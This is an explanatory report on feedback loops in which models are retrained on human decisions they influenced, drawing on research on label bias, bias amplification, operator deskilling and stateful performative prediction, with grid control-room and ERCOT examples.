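In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), the outcome could change with what participants saw as well as with how fast the machine adapted. Some participants saw only their current cost, while others saw a small heat map of the costs around the cursor. A control room that redesigned its screens could therefore reach a different equilibrium even if its operators, model and retraining schedule stayed the same.

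## What if the model learns from decisions it has already influenced?

In most of the examples so far, the log eventually recorded what happened, such as whether the line overloaded. Many models learn instead from what people decided, because nobody finds out what the right decision was. A hospital that trains a model to diagnose patients usually has only its doctors' diagnoses to train it on, and some of those are wrong. *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, an introduction for physicians, gives the example of pneumonia treatment, where if doctors mostly prescribed one antibiotic, a model trained on their records will recommend it too, even if another drug works better.

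Some decisions also prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. According to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), biomedical researchers commonly assume that such decisions were correct and fill in the missing outcomes on that basis.

Once doctors use the model, their diagnoses partly reflect its advice, and the hospital trains the next model on those diagnoses. The patient's disease doesn't depend on the model, so the correct diagnosis stays the same from round to round, but the model changes how close the doctors' diagnoses come to it.

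### Improvement and decline

In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) analyze a loop in which a firm deploys a model, people make decisions with its help, and the firm trains the next model to reproduce those decisions. A decision's quality is how close it is to the right answer, which the firm can't observe. The paper's "collaborative characteristic function" is a curve that gives, for each level of model quality, the average quality of the decisions people make with the model's help.

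If the new model reproduces the latest decisions perfectly, it is exactly as good as they were. A graph can then show the loop, with a curve that plots the quality of assisted decisions on the vertical axis against the model's quality on the horizontal axis. Moving up from the first model's quality to the curve shows how well people decide with that model, and moving across to the 45-degree line gives the quality of the next model. The same two steps then repeat for each new model. The next model is better where the curve lies above the line, because people improve on the current model's advice, and worse where the curve lies below it, because they make worse decisions than it recommends.

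The stable points are where the curve meets the line. As on Simon's graph of poll forecasts, a continuous curve must meet the line at least once. If it meets the line several times, the first model's quality can determine where the loop ends up. If the curve never falls below the line, quality can't decline from one round to the next. It also can't rise forever, because there is a best possible answer and a smallest improvement the firm would notice, so the loop stops after a limited number of rounds. If the curve never rises above the line, the same argument applies in reverse.

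Suppose the grid control room adds a second model that recommends one of two measures whenever the line needs relief. Both prevent the overload, but one causes less wear on the equipment. Wear takes years to show, so nobody can check whether the operators chose the better measure, and the engineers train each new model on what the operators chose.

Two control rooms start with the same model, which recommends the better measure in 80 percent of cases. In each room, the operators override 100 of the first 1,000 recommendations. In room A, 70 of the overrides correct a mistake and 30 replace a good recommendation with a bad one, so the operators choose the better measure in 84 percent of cases. In room B the numbers are reversed, and they do so in 76 percent. If the operators go on correcting the same share of bad recommendations and rejecting the same share of good ones, the rooms drift apart:

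| Model | Room A: good recommendations | Room A: overrides | Room B: good recommendations | Room B: overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 9% | 76% | 10% |
| 3 | 86% | 8% | 73% | 10% |
| 4 | 88% | 8% | 71% | 11% |
| Stable point | 90% | 7% | 63% | 11% |

The engineers see only the overrides. After the first month, the overrides are the same in both rooms, and each new model reproduces the operators' decisions equally well. Later, overrides become rarer in room A, but that wouldn't prove its model had improved, because operators who had stopped checking the recommendations would also override fewer of them. At either stable point, good and bad overrides cancel out.

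Looking for the performatively optimal model would not help either. If the loss counts disagreements with the operators' decisions, a model whose advice the operators always followed would have a performative risk of zero, however bad that advice was.

Recording outcomes doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, proves that records of the facts of each case, the action someone took and the outcome can't alone establish whether people are using private knowledge to choose their actions well. The proof constructs two causal explanations that produce identical records, though only one explanation involves expertise.

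In practice, a new model doesn't reproduce the latest decisions perfectly. Sühr and colleagues represent this by tilting the 45-degree line. The line becomes steeper if the model is worse than the decisions it learned from, and each retraining then loses part of people's improvement. Suppose every new model in room A were right 5 percentage points less often than the operators whose decisions it learned from. The second model would be right in 79 percent of cases instead of 84, and the loop would settle at about 77 percent. Room A would then decline too, although its operators improve on every model they receive.

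### When the test labels move toward the model

The firm may even measure progress where there is none. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label quotations from community conversations, many of them about Covid vaccination in New York. Only some of the workers saw labels suggested by a language model. The study had 410 participants, and five people labeled each quotation.

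The researchers then graded GPT-4's labels against those of the majority, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both tests. A firm that had only the second score would think the model much better than it appeared in the first test.

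The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. Without them, the majority found 4 quotations in which people based their vaccination decision on data, and with them it found 19. We can't say which count is right, because the categories leave room for judgment and the unassisted workers often disagreed with one another. The workers were not experts, and people who know a subject well might resist the suggestions more.

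Labels of this kind affect the models that learn from them. In an experiment described in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), changing only the labels used to train a small language model made a difference of 13.5 percentage points in its accuracy on cases that physicians had labeled.

### Packing a knapsack with advice

To draw the curve for a real task, Sühr and colleagues needed a task whose answers they could check. They chose the knapsack problem, in which a person picks from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. People find the problem hard, but a computer can find the best solution, so each answer is scored as a percentage of the best possible value. Filling the knapsack at random scores about 60 percent.

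In total, 1,408 people in the United Kingdom completed the study online. The researchers excluded 119 who had reloaded the page or used the back button, leaving 1,289. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, and others saw the solution of one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72 to 92 percent.

People's results depended little on the quality of the advice. They scored 89.4 percent on average with the worst model and 92.6 percent with the best, while a comparable group without advice scored 90.9 percent. People with the worst model scored more than 17 points higher than the model did alone, but no better than people without advice, and possibly slightly worse. With the best model, they scored only half a point higher than the model alone, which could have been chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore put the stable point at about 92 percent.

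Such a flat curve would make the loop settle quickly. If the curve is a straight line between its two ends, a firm that started with the worst model would reach 89 percent after one retraining and 92 percent after two. But 92 percent is less than two percentage points above what people achieved alone, so the loop would repair a bad model without improving much on human performance.

The stable point could have been higher if people had always submitted the better of their own solution and the model's. The screen showed the value of both, but many people didn't choose the better one, and they gave up more value this way as the models improved. People followed good models more often, but when they didn't, their own solution was more likely to be worse than the model's.

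Bonuses made no significant difference to the scores of people working alone. They averaged 89.7 percent without a bonus and between 88.6 and 90 percent with bonuses of 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70. The researchers tested the different bonuses only on people without advice, so the result doesn't show whether a bonus would make people use a model's advice better.

Where the stable point lies also depends on how one defines quality. When Sühr and colleagues counted only perfect solutions, which people working alone found about 20 percent of the time, people improved significantly on all six models. By that measure, the tested range contains no stable point.

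The more serious limitation is that the researchers did not run the loop. To save money and test all six models at once, they trained the models on optimal solutions instead of participants' answers. The curve therefore shows how people respond to models of a given quality, but not to models that have learned from people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that two equally good models can draw different reactions. A model trained on people's answers would tend to repeat their typical mistakes, which people may find harder to notice than the mistakes of a model trained on correct solutions. The study also found no declining path, and its results don't cover models that score below 72 percent.

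### A network trained on people's judgments

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained a model on human judgments and showed its answers to other people. First, 50 participants saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. This bias appeared mostly at the beginning, and the rate was close to 50 percent later on.

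The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgments. On new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time, so a bias of 3 percentage points had grown to 15. The bias grew because the labels were noisy. Participants were right only 63 percent of the time, and when labels are hard to predict from the faces, the network fits them better by leaning toward the more common answer. Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" for every group.

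Next, 50 new participants judged groups of faces, saw the network's answer after each judgment and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3 percent of their first answers on average, and in 61.4 percent in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that group, so they had learned the bias and were not just deferring to the network case by case.

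When the researchers replaced the network with people, the bias didn't grow. People who had studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 55 percent of the time, and participants who then saw these people's answers showed no significant change. Participants also learned less bias from the network when the researchers presented it as a person, and they became more biased over time when the researchers presented people as an AI.

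The network was right 66 percent of the time, slightly more often than the people who had trained it, but it was also far more biased than they were. Measuring accuracy alone would have shown a small improvement and missed the increase in bias.

By a rough calculation, the network multiplied the bias by five, and by the last block people had taken on about three quarters of the network's bias. If both figures held, the bias would nearly quadruple each round until everyone called every group sad. They probably wouldn't hold, because people who have learned from the same network may give more consistent answers, and the network amplifies consistent answers less. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the influenced judgments.

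Their other experiments show that the influence can also be good. Participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, alongside simple algorithms that the researchers had programmed. Participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with an accurate algorithm, while their estimates rose by 2 points with one that overestimated by 25 points. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large by the researchers' measures.

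### Several rounds with experts

Radiologists in Oslo came closer to the full loop. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for detecting brain bleeds on CT scans. Over three months in 2024, hospital staff used it on scans from 2,167 patients, and the researchers retrained it twice. On cases from the hospital, the chance that it rated a random scan with a bleed above a random scan without one rose from 0.873 to 0.913 and then to 0.949.

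Only the last step used feedback from the deployed model. The second version learned from additional public and hospital data, while the third added 40 cases that radiologists had annotated after reviewing the model's output. On a test set that the researchers kept out of training, the third version found all the bleeds, up from 98.6 percent, but cleared only 90 percent of the healthy scans, down from 94 percent. Its gain on hospital cases was much larger but is hard to interpret. The study had no control group, and the hospital test used all 154 bleeds from the study period, so it may have included some of the 40 training cases. The radiologists' reports also served as the right answers, and the model's result was usually available about half an hour before the report.

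*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied experts who had no answer key. Ten licensed therapists checked notes from first appointments against 13 criteria, first alone and later with a language model's verdict on the screen. The share of criteria they passed rose by only about 2 percentage points overall, but individual changes ranged from −35 to +35 points. The large changes occurred on criteria where the therapists agreed with the model more than 90 percent of the time. They became stricter on treatment plans and more lenient on trauma history.

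McLeod and colleagues can't tell whether the therapists were noticing things they had previously missed or deferring to the model. The first explanation is plausible for trauma history, because the information may be scattered through a note. Other changes could also have contributed, since the company introduced the tool for everyone at once. Nobody retrained the model on the new verdicts.

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, observe that research on how people and AI complement each other has considered only single steps. A study that trained several models in turn, each on the decisions of experts who had used the previous one, would fill this gap. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that academic researchers in medicine have no systematic science of retraining and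 give more recognition to new models than to retraining.

Such a study would also need labels that the model hadn't influenced, and switching the model off may not be enough to get them. *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, an article from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, describes a clinician named Rickard who treated children with swollen kidneys. Over three years, the share of these children Rickard sent for an invasive scan fell from 80 percent to 58 percent. The hospital was still testing the model without using it for care, but Rickard had begun to anticipate its predictions. This is a single case, and the hospital considers the change beneficial. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) summarizes experiments by Vicente and Matute in which the effect was harmful. People who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated diagnosis task repeated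 its errors when they later decided alone.

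## What if people's response depends on the past?

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in the basic theory, people react to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed, so putting an old model back also brings back the old behavior. But real operators have habits, may hear about a change late, and may lose skills they no longer practice.

### A transition map

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, Tr. It takes the previous round's distribution d as well as the current model θ, and returns the next distribution:

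d′ = Tr(d; θ)

A response is stateful if it depends on the past. The data can then keep changing while the model stays the same, because people are still adjusting to it. Stability is therefore a property of a model and a distribution together. The model must be the best fit to the distribution, and the distribution must stay the same as long as the model is in use. A model that fits the latest log perfectly may not be stable, because the operators may still be changing their habits.

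For a guarantee, Brown and colleagues limit the influence of both the past and the model:

W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε·W(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below 1 and the engineers leave a model in place, the influence of history fades and the data approach a single distribution that depends only on that model. Retraining after every round converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so this condition requires ε to be below one half. When responses don't depend on the past, the corresponding condition is only that ε is below 1.

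Brown and colleagues show with a small example that the stricter limit is necessary. The outcome in each round is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the previous outcome and θ is the current prediction. A retrained model predicts the previous outcome, so θ = y and the next outcome is 1 + 2εθ. The dependence on the past therefore doubles the prediction's effect. With ε = 0.6, each change in the prediction is 1.2 times the one before, so the predictions grow without bound.

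The transition map also changes the definition of an optimal model. Brown and colleagues define it as the model with the lowest long-run loss, measured after people have fully adapted to it. They show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.5, this bound is twice the one without memory.

### Operators who adapt gradually

One of their examples is gradual adjustment. In each round, the data move a fixed share κ (kappa) of the way from where they were to the full response:

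Tr(d; θ) = (1 − κ)d + κD(θ)

With κ = 1, this is the basic theory again. In the control room with b = −1.2, retraining made the predictions alternate between 0.30 and 0. Suppose now that the operators move only halfway to their full response each month. The full response to the first prediction, 0.30, would cut the overload rate by 36 percentage points, which is more than the 30 percent it starts from. Halfway is a cut of 18 points, so in the first month the line overloads in 12 percent of the hours. The second model therefore predicts 0.12, and the full response to that is a cut of 14.4 points. In the second month the operators move halfway from 18 to 14.4, so the cut is 16.2 points and the overload rate is 13.8 percent.

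| Month | Full response at once | Halfway each month | Full response, one month late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.138 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.136 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.136 | 0.30 |

The table gives the risk on the screens. In the middle column, the new log is an equal mixture of the previous overload rate, which is what the current model predicts, and the full response to that model. The next prediction is therefore

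0.5p + 0.5(0.30 − 1.2p) = 0.15 − 0.1p.

Each retraining shrinks the error to a tenth of its previous size and changes its sign. The stable prediction is still 0.136, because how slowly the operators adjusted doesn't matter once they have settled.

In general, each retraining multiplies the error by 1 − κ(1 − b). At b = −1.2, retraining converges as long as the operators move less than 91 percent of the way each month, and even at b = −5 it converges if they move less than a third of the way. The theorem of Brown and colleagues doesn't cover the case of b = −1.2, because the operators' ε is 0.6, which makes ε(1 + β/γ) equal to 1.2. The theorem must also hold when the past reinforces the model's effect, whereas here old habits dampen an overreaction.

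The right-hand column shows that the predictions settle only if the response is gradual. If every operator reacts in full to last month's number, the cycle continues but takes four months instead of two. If half of them react immediately and the other half a month late, the predictions settle, with each round eventually leaving about 77 percent of the previous round's error.

When operators are slow, the predictions follow the same formula as when the engineers move each prediction only halfway toward the latest log. The benefits of slowness don't combine if both sides are slow. With half steps on both sides, about half of the error remains after each round, compared with a tenth when only one side is slow.

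Another strategy is to wait for people to adapt before retraining. Brown and colleagues analyze it, and in a simulation with three groups of loan applicants who learned about new models at different times, waiting reduced the number of retrainings but took longer overall. In the control room, waiting can restart the cycling. If the engineers fit each model only to the last month of data before retraining, each error is 0.65 times the previous one when they retrain every two months and 0.93 times when they retrain every three months. At four months the factor is 1.06 and the predictions no longer settle, because the operators have by then almost reached the full response that caused the cycle.

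Slow adaptation doesn't make a self-fulfilling loop with b above 1 converge, because the factor, 1 + κ(b − 1), is above 1 for any κ above zero. On the video site with b = 1.2, the predictions for the first video rose from 3 to 6.6 to 10.9 minutes. If viewers move halfway each round, the predictions rise from 3 to 4.8 to 6.8 to 9.0. The growth is slower but has no limit, so a team that watches the loop for only a few rounds could mistake it for a healthy increase in viewing. With b between 0 and 1, retraining still converges, but slow adaptation delays convergence.

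All of these results depend on how people adapt, which engineers can rarely verify. Farina and Perdomo proved that their guarantee for online algorithms holds however people's responses depend on past models, but it covers only the average over the whole sequence.

### When part of the change comes from outside

To allow for outside causes such as the seasons, *Partially Performative Prediction* describes the data in round t as a mixture:

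D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here P_t is a distribution that no model affects, and α_t is its share of the data. The formula resembles the one for gradual adjustment, except that the second component there was people's response to earlier models.

A constant outside share α weakens the feedback by reducing its ratio to (1 − α)ρ, so retraining can converge even when people respond more strongly. Suppose that in a quarter of the hours the operators are busy with another line, and this line overloads in 30 percent of those hours no matter what the screens show. With b = −1.2 in the other hours, the overall rate is 0.30 − 0.9p. Retraining now converges to 0.158, but slowly, because each round removes only 10 percent of the error.

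If the overload rate in the unattended hours rose to 50 percent, the stable prediction would increase to 0.184. A larger outside share therefore makes each stable point easier to reach but may move it further between rounds.

Which effect is stronger depends on how much the outside part varies. *Partially Performative Prediction* reports simulations based on the credit records of 30,000 people. When the outside part changed at random in every round, retraining did better if the outside part's share shrank quickly. When the outside part stayed fixed, retraining did better the larger that share was, and best when there was no feedback.

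### Controllers that change what they control

Unlike a predictive model, a controller acts directly and repeatedly on a system whose condition carries over from one moment to the next. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study controllers that also change how the system itself behaves. One of their examples is a self-driving car that makes pedestrians and nearby drivers behave differently, so the traffic differs from what the car's designers had in mind.

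They write the system as

x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B u_t + w_t,

where x_t is the system's state, u_t the controller's action and w_t a random disturbance. The matrix A_t describes how the present state carries over into the next one. A policy is the rule by which the controller chooses its actions, and the policy affects the distribution of A_t. Cai and colleagues call a policy performatively stable if it has the lowest expected total cost under the dynamics that it brings about. Retraining here means computing the best policy for the dynamics recorded under the current one.

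In the basic theory there is one sensitivity, ε. A controller that acts over T steps has one for each step, ε_0 to ε_{T−1}. Cai and colleagues prove that there is exactly one stable policy, and that repeated retraining reaches it, if

Σ_t ε_t (ν_{t+1} + … + ν_T) < μ̃.

The weights ν measure how strongly a change in the dynamics affects later steps, and μ̃ is the curvature of the total cost, which plays the role of γ. Sensitivity at an early step matters more than at a late one because it affects every state that follows.

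How tightly the condition limits each sensitivity depends on whether the system is stable in the engineering sense. In a stable system, disturbances die out by themselves, as a swinging lamp comes to rest. The condition then holds if the sum of the sensitivities stays below a threshold, whatever their order. In an unstable system, disturbances grow, as when a broom balanced on one hand starts to tip. If they grow by a factor g at every step, the condition can hold only if each sensitivity ε_t is below a constant divided by g^(T−t) − 1. With growth of 10 percent per step over 60 steps, the limit on the first sensitivity is about 3,000 times tighter than the limit on the last.

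The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that breaks these limits may still have a stable policy. However, simulations by Cai and colleagues were consistent with the theory. The simulated investor traded ten stocks over 60 days, using a strategy that changed how prices moved. With unstable dynamics, learning diverged when the largest sensitivities came first or the order was random, and converged when the largest came last. With stable dynamics, it converged in every order.

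This suggests that when people work with an automatic controller, their reactions at the start of a disturbance matter most, especially if the system can't steady itself. The theory doesn't apply directly to the control room, though, because it assumes the policy can change only the random variation in the dynamics around a fixed average, while the operators' reactions change the average overload rate.

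### Skill that decays

So far, the past has mattered through habits that take time to adjust to the current model. Using the model could also reduce people's ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

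The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

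Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but other causes are possible. AI use was randomly assigned only after the introduction, so the comparison between before and after was not randomized. The first period fell mostly in autumn and the second in winter. The later patients were about three years younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. Nobody recorded why more than a third of the patients had come. The doctors were also busier. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, excluding the first 100 at each center after the introduction. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas whether or not AI had affected their skill.

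Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Sánchez (2026) reviews AI in clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and judges that the evidence doesn't show how large or lasting such effects are.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period, 26.7 percent during it and 27.2 percent after it. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After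 adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss might therefore appear while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. But the confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. These doctors had gained nothing from using the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

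AI may even build skill if people use it early in their training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors who had trained with or without AI. Those who had trained with it got better results when they later worked independently, but with so few doctors, differences in talent could explain this.

Aviation offers a partial comparison. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact even if they rarely practiced it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The study didn't measure the pilots' skills before they used automation, so it can't show that automation caused these gaps. If the pattern holds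 elsewhere, it is a concern for control rooms, since most of an operator's skill lies in diagnosing problems and deciding what to do.

### Why a rollback may not restore performance

When a new model causes trouble, engineers often go back to an earlier one. This works if people respond only to the current model, but it may fail if they have changed in the meantime.

In the control room with b = −0.8, the first model showed a risk of 30 percent and the line overloaded in 6 percent of the hours. Suppose that after two years with the model, the operators watch the line less closely on their own, and the stable signal s rises from 0.30 to 0.36. If the engineers put the first model back, the line overloads in 0.36 − 0.8 × 0.30, or 12 percent, of the hours. If they switch the screens off, the rate is 36 percent instead of the original 30.

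The rollback log wouldn't show what the operators had lost. The rate would also be 12 percent if they watched the line as closely as before but had become worse at relieving it, with s still 0.30 and b now −0.6. In that case, switching the screens off would return the rate to the original 30 percent. Comparing two logs with different predictions would distinguish these explanations, but only if the operators' skill hardly changed between the logs.

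Regular retraining can hide the loss. As s rises from 0.30 to 0.36, the stable prediction rises from 0.167 to 0.20, and the overload rate rises with it. Every model fits its log, so the engineers might attribute the increase to growing demand for electricity. The loss would matter most if the model failed in a rare emergency and the operators had to manage without it.

Comparing days with and without the model doesn't avoid the problem, since the same people work on both. If AI caused the drop in Poland, a comparison made after its introduction would use a baseline of doctors who found adenomas in 22.4 percent of cases, down from 28.4 percent before. The AI's measured benefit would then include 6 percentage points of detection that the doctors had previously achieved alone.

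Whether a rollback eventually works depends on the transition map. If the map meets the condition of Brown and colleagues with ε below 1, the influence of past behavior fades and the old model brings back the old behavior, though perhaps only after months. The map for operator skill may not meet that condition. Operators who can still spot trouble unaided stay in practice by doing so, while those below a certain skill level wait for the alarm and lose the skill they have left. The same model can then have two stable states, one with skilled operators and one without, and switching back to it after skills have fallen leaves the control room in the second. If experienced staff have retired and their successors learned the job with the model on, nobody may remember the old routine.

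Retraining people is the obvious response, but it is unclear which training works. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

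## Which infrastructure systems learn from operators they influence?

A system learns from operators it influences if its output changes what they do, and their actions change the data its next version learns from. Developers of infrastructure systems have documented parts of this loop but rarely all of it. The closest case is a demand forecast in Texas, where large electricity consumers react to the forecast instead of operators.

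| System | What it predicts or decides | Do people's reactions enter the training data? | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas forecast of flexible consumers | How much power they will use | Yes, but they may be reacting to other forecasts | Daily |
| Grid control-room assistants | How to relieve overloaded lines | Planned | Nights or weekends, in one proposal |
| Predictive maintenance | Which machines will fail | Plausible, through repairs that prevent failures | Varies |
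| MAHALO, an air traffic tool | How to keep aircraft apart | Only behavior from before the advice | Trained once |
| ACAS X, for collision avoidance | What a pilot should do to avoid a crash | Only through the designers' assumptions | When designers compute a new version |
| Cloud operations | Which servers will fail or overload | Plausible | Varies |

### Predicting the Texas peak

Many large consumers in Texas pay for the transmission network according to their demand during the quarter-hour of highest total demand in each of June, July, August and September. Nobody knows for certain which quarter-hour counts until the month is over, so consumers try to predict it and cut their use at likely times. In 2025 the charge was $68.55 per kilowatt. A factory that used one megawatt less at all four peaks would save about $68,550 the next year.

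*Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (Collins, 2026) presents an assessment by the consultancy Charles River Associates for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. On 24 days in the summer of 2024, consumers cut demand by at least 2,500 megawatts between 4 and 5 p.m., mostly because of the transmission charge. The largest cut was 4,949 megawatts, about 6 percent of the following summer's highest peak of 83,968 megawatts.

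A cut of this size can move a predicted peak to another day. Suppose everyone expects demand of 84,000 megawatts on Tuesday and 81,000 on Wednesday. If consumers cut 4,949 megawatts on Tuesday only, demand that day falls to about 79,000 and the peak moves to Wednesday. A careful consumer therefore has to cut on both days. This helps explain why consumers made large cuts on 24 days that summer, even though at most four of those days can have contained a peak that counted.

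Consumers cut power use to lower their bills, which doesn't always help when the grid is under most strain. In Texas, that is often in the evening, when solar power fades. On the same 24 days, the average cut was 3,509 megawatts in the late afternoon but 1,331 in the hour when demand minus wind and solar output was highest. In a 2023 sample of about 30,000 homes whose suppliers could adjust their thermostats, the average home used more power than normal in that evening hour on some days, because the supplier's control had just ended and the thermostats had returned to their old settings. This is a small stateful response, since evening demand depended on what the afternoon's prediction had made people do.

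ERCOT also trains models on this behavior. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) describes a forecast for large flexible consumers, mostly cryptocurrency miners, which use about 3,700 megawatts. ERCOT retrains the models at the start of each day and updates the short-range forecast every five minutes. Butler found that miners cut their use much less on summer days when nobody expects especially high demand, so the forecasters treat those days separately. They rank past days and the days of the coming week by demand. If a coming day falls among the top 11, they use a consumption curve fitted to days when miners responded strongly.

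Butler explains in the slides that the model should predict when "the market thinks" the peak will occur, which may not be when it does occur, so ERCOT is forecasting other people's forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani's regress would begin if the miners also watched ERCOT's forecast of them, but Butler doesn't say whether they do. They could be following ERCOT's general demand forecasts, or the advice that some electricity suppliers sell about likely peaks. The evidence shows that predictions of a peak change demand and that the changed demand enters the next day's training data, but not how much of the change this model causes. As of June 2025, adding the model to the control room's tools was still a next step, so its effect on ERCOT's operators was also unknown.

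The same behavior also enters a much slower forecast. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025), its long-term load forecast, assumes that flexible consumers cut their use to 50 percent of its usual level in the summer hours when the charge applies, because ERCOT has observed that drop. The assumption depends on the charge, which the state's utility commission is reviewing. If the commission changes it, consumers will have a different reason to cut their use, and years of logs will reflect behavior under the old rule.

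### The overloads that never happened

ERCOT at least sees how much power people used. But when operators prevent an overload, the log contains no overload and no indication that one was coming. This is label loss, where a preventive action removes the outcome a model would need to learn from.

In the invented control room, much depends on how such hours are treated. The stable model with b = −0.8 shows a risk of 16.7 percent. Suppose that stepping in cuts the chance of an overload from 30 percent to 5 percent. For overloads to occur at the observed rate of 16.7 percent, the operators must step in during about 533 of every 1,000 hours. The line then overloads in 27 of those hours and in 140 of the other 467, for a total of 167. Without the operators it would have overloaded in 300 hours, so they prevented 133 overloads, but the log can't show which of the 533 interventions prevented them.

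The next model's prediction depends on how engineers treat the interventions in this log. If they train on the log as it stands, the model predicts 16.7 percent, which is the risk with operators on watch. If they leave out every hour with an intervention, it predicts 140/467, or 30 percent, which matches the risk with nobody on watch only if operators choose at random when to intervene. Real operators probably step in when they notice signs of trouble that aren't in the model's inputs, so the remaining hours would be safer and the estimate would be too low. If the engineers count every intervention as an overload that would otherwise have happened, the model predicts 67 percent.

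Power engineers have an advantage because they can calculate how electricity would have flowed had operators acted differently. In *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*, Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017) used such calculations to search the archives of RTE, the French transmission operator. RTE stores the state of its grid every five minutes but does not uniformly record why operators made changes. An operator may have opened a switch to relieve a line, allow maintenance or run a routine test.

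The researchers took the grid's connections at one moment and combined them with the production and consumption from up to 24 hours later. If a simulation of this combination showed an overloaded line, a change made in between may have prevented the overload. They then searched the recorded changes for one that would remove the overload by itself. In the first six months of 2012, they simulated 1,163,940 such combinations and found 81,476 unsafe ones. They found such a change for about a fifth of these, which gave 3,266 different remedial actions.

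This recovers some of the lost labels, but the combination becomes less realistic as the gap between the two moments grows, because operators would have done something else in the meantime. The researchers also used a simpler safety test than RTE does in practice. The full test checks that the grid would survive the loss of any one component, and would have taken 10,000 times as much computation.

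### Assistants that would learn from operators

Donnot and colleagues planned to train an assistant on these past actions, so that it would imitate what RTE's operators had done in similar situations. A simulator would check each suggestion before anyone saw it. Imitation is useful because operators know things that no database contains, such as that a particular breaker is in bad shape and best left alone. The researchers proposed retraining the models at weekends, or at night if they had enough computing power.

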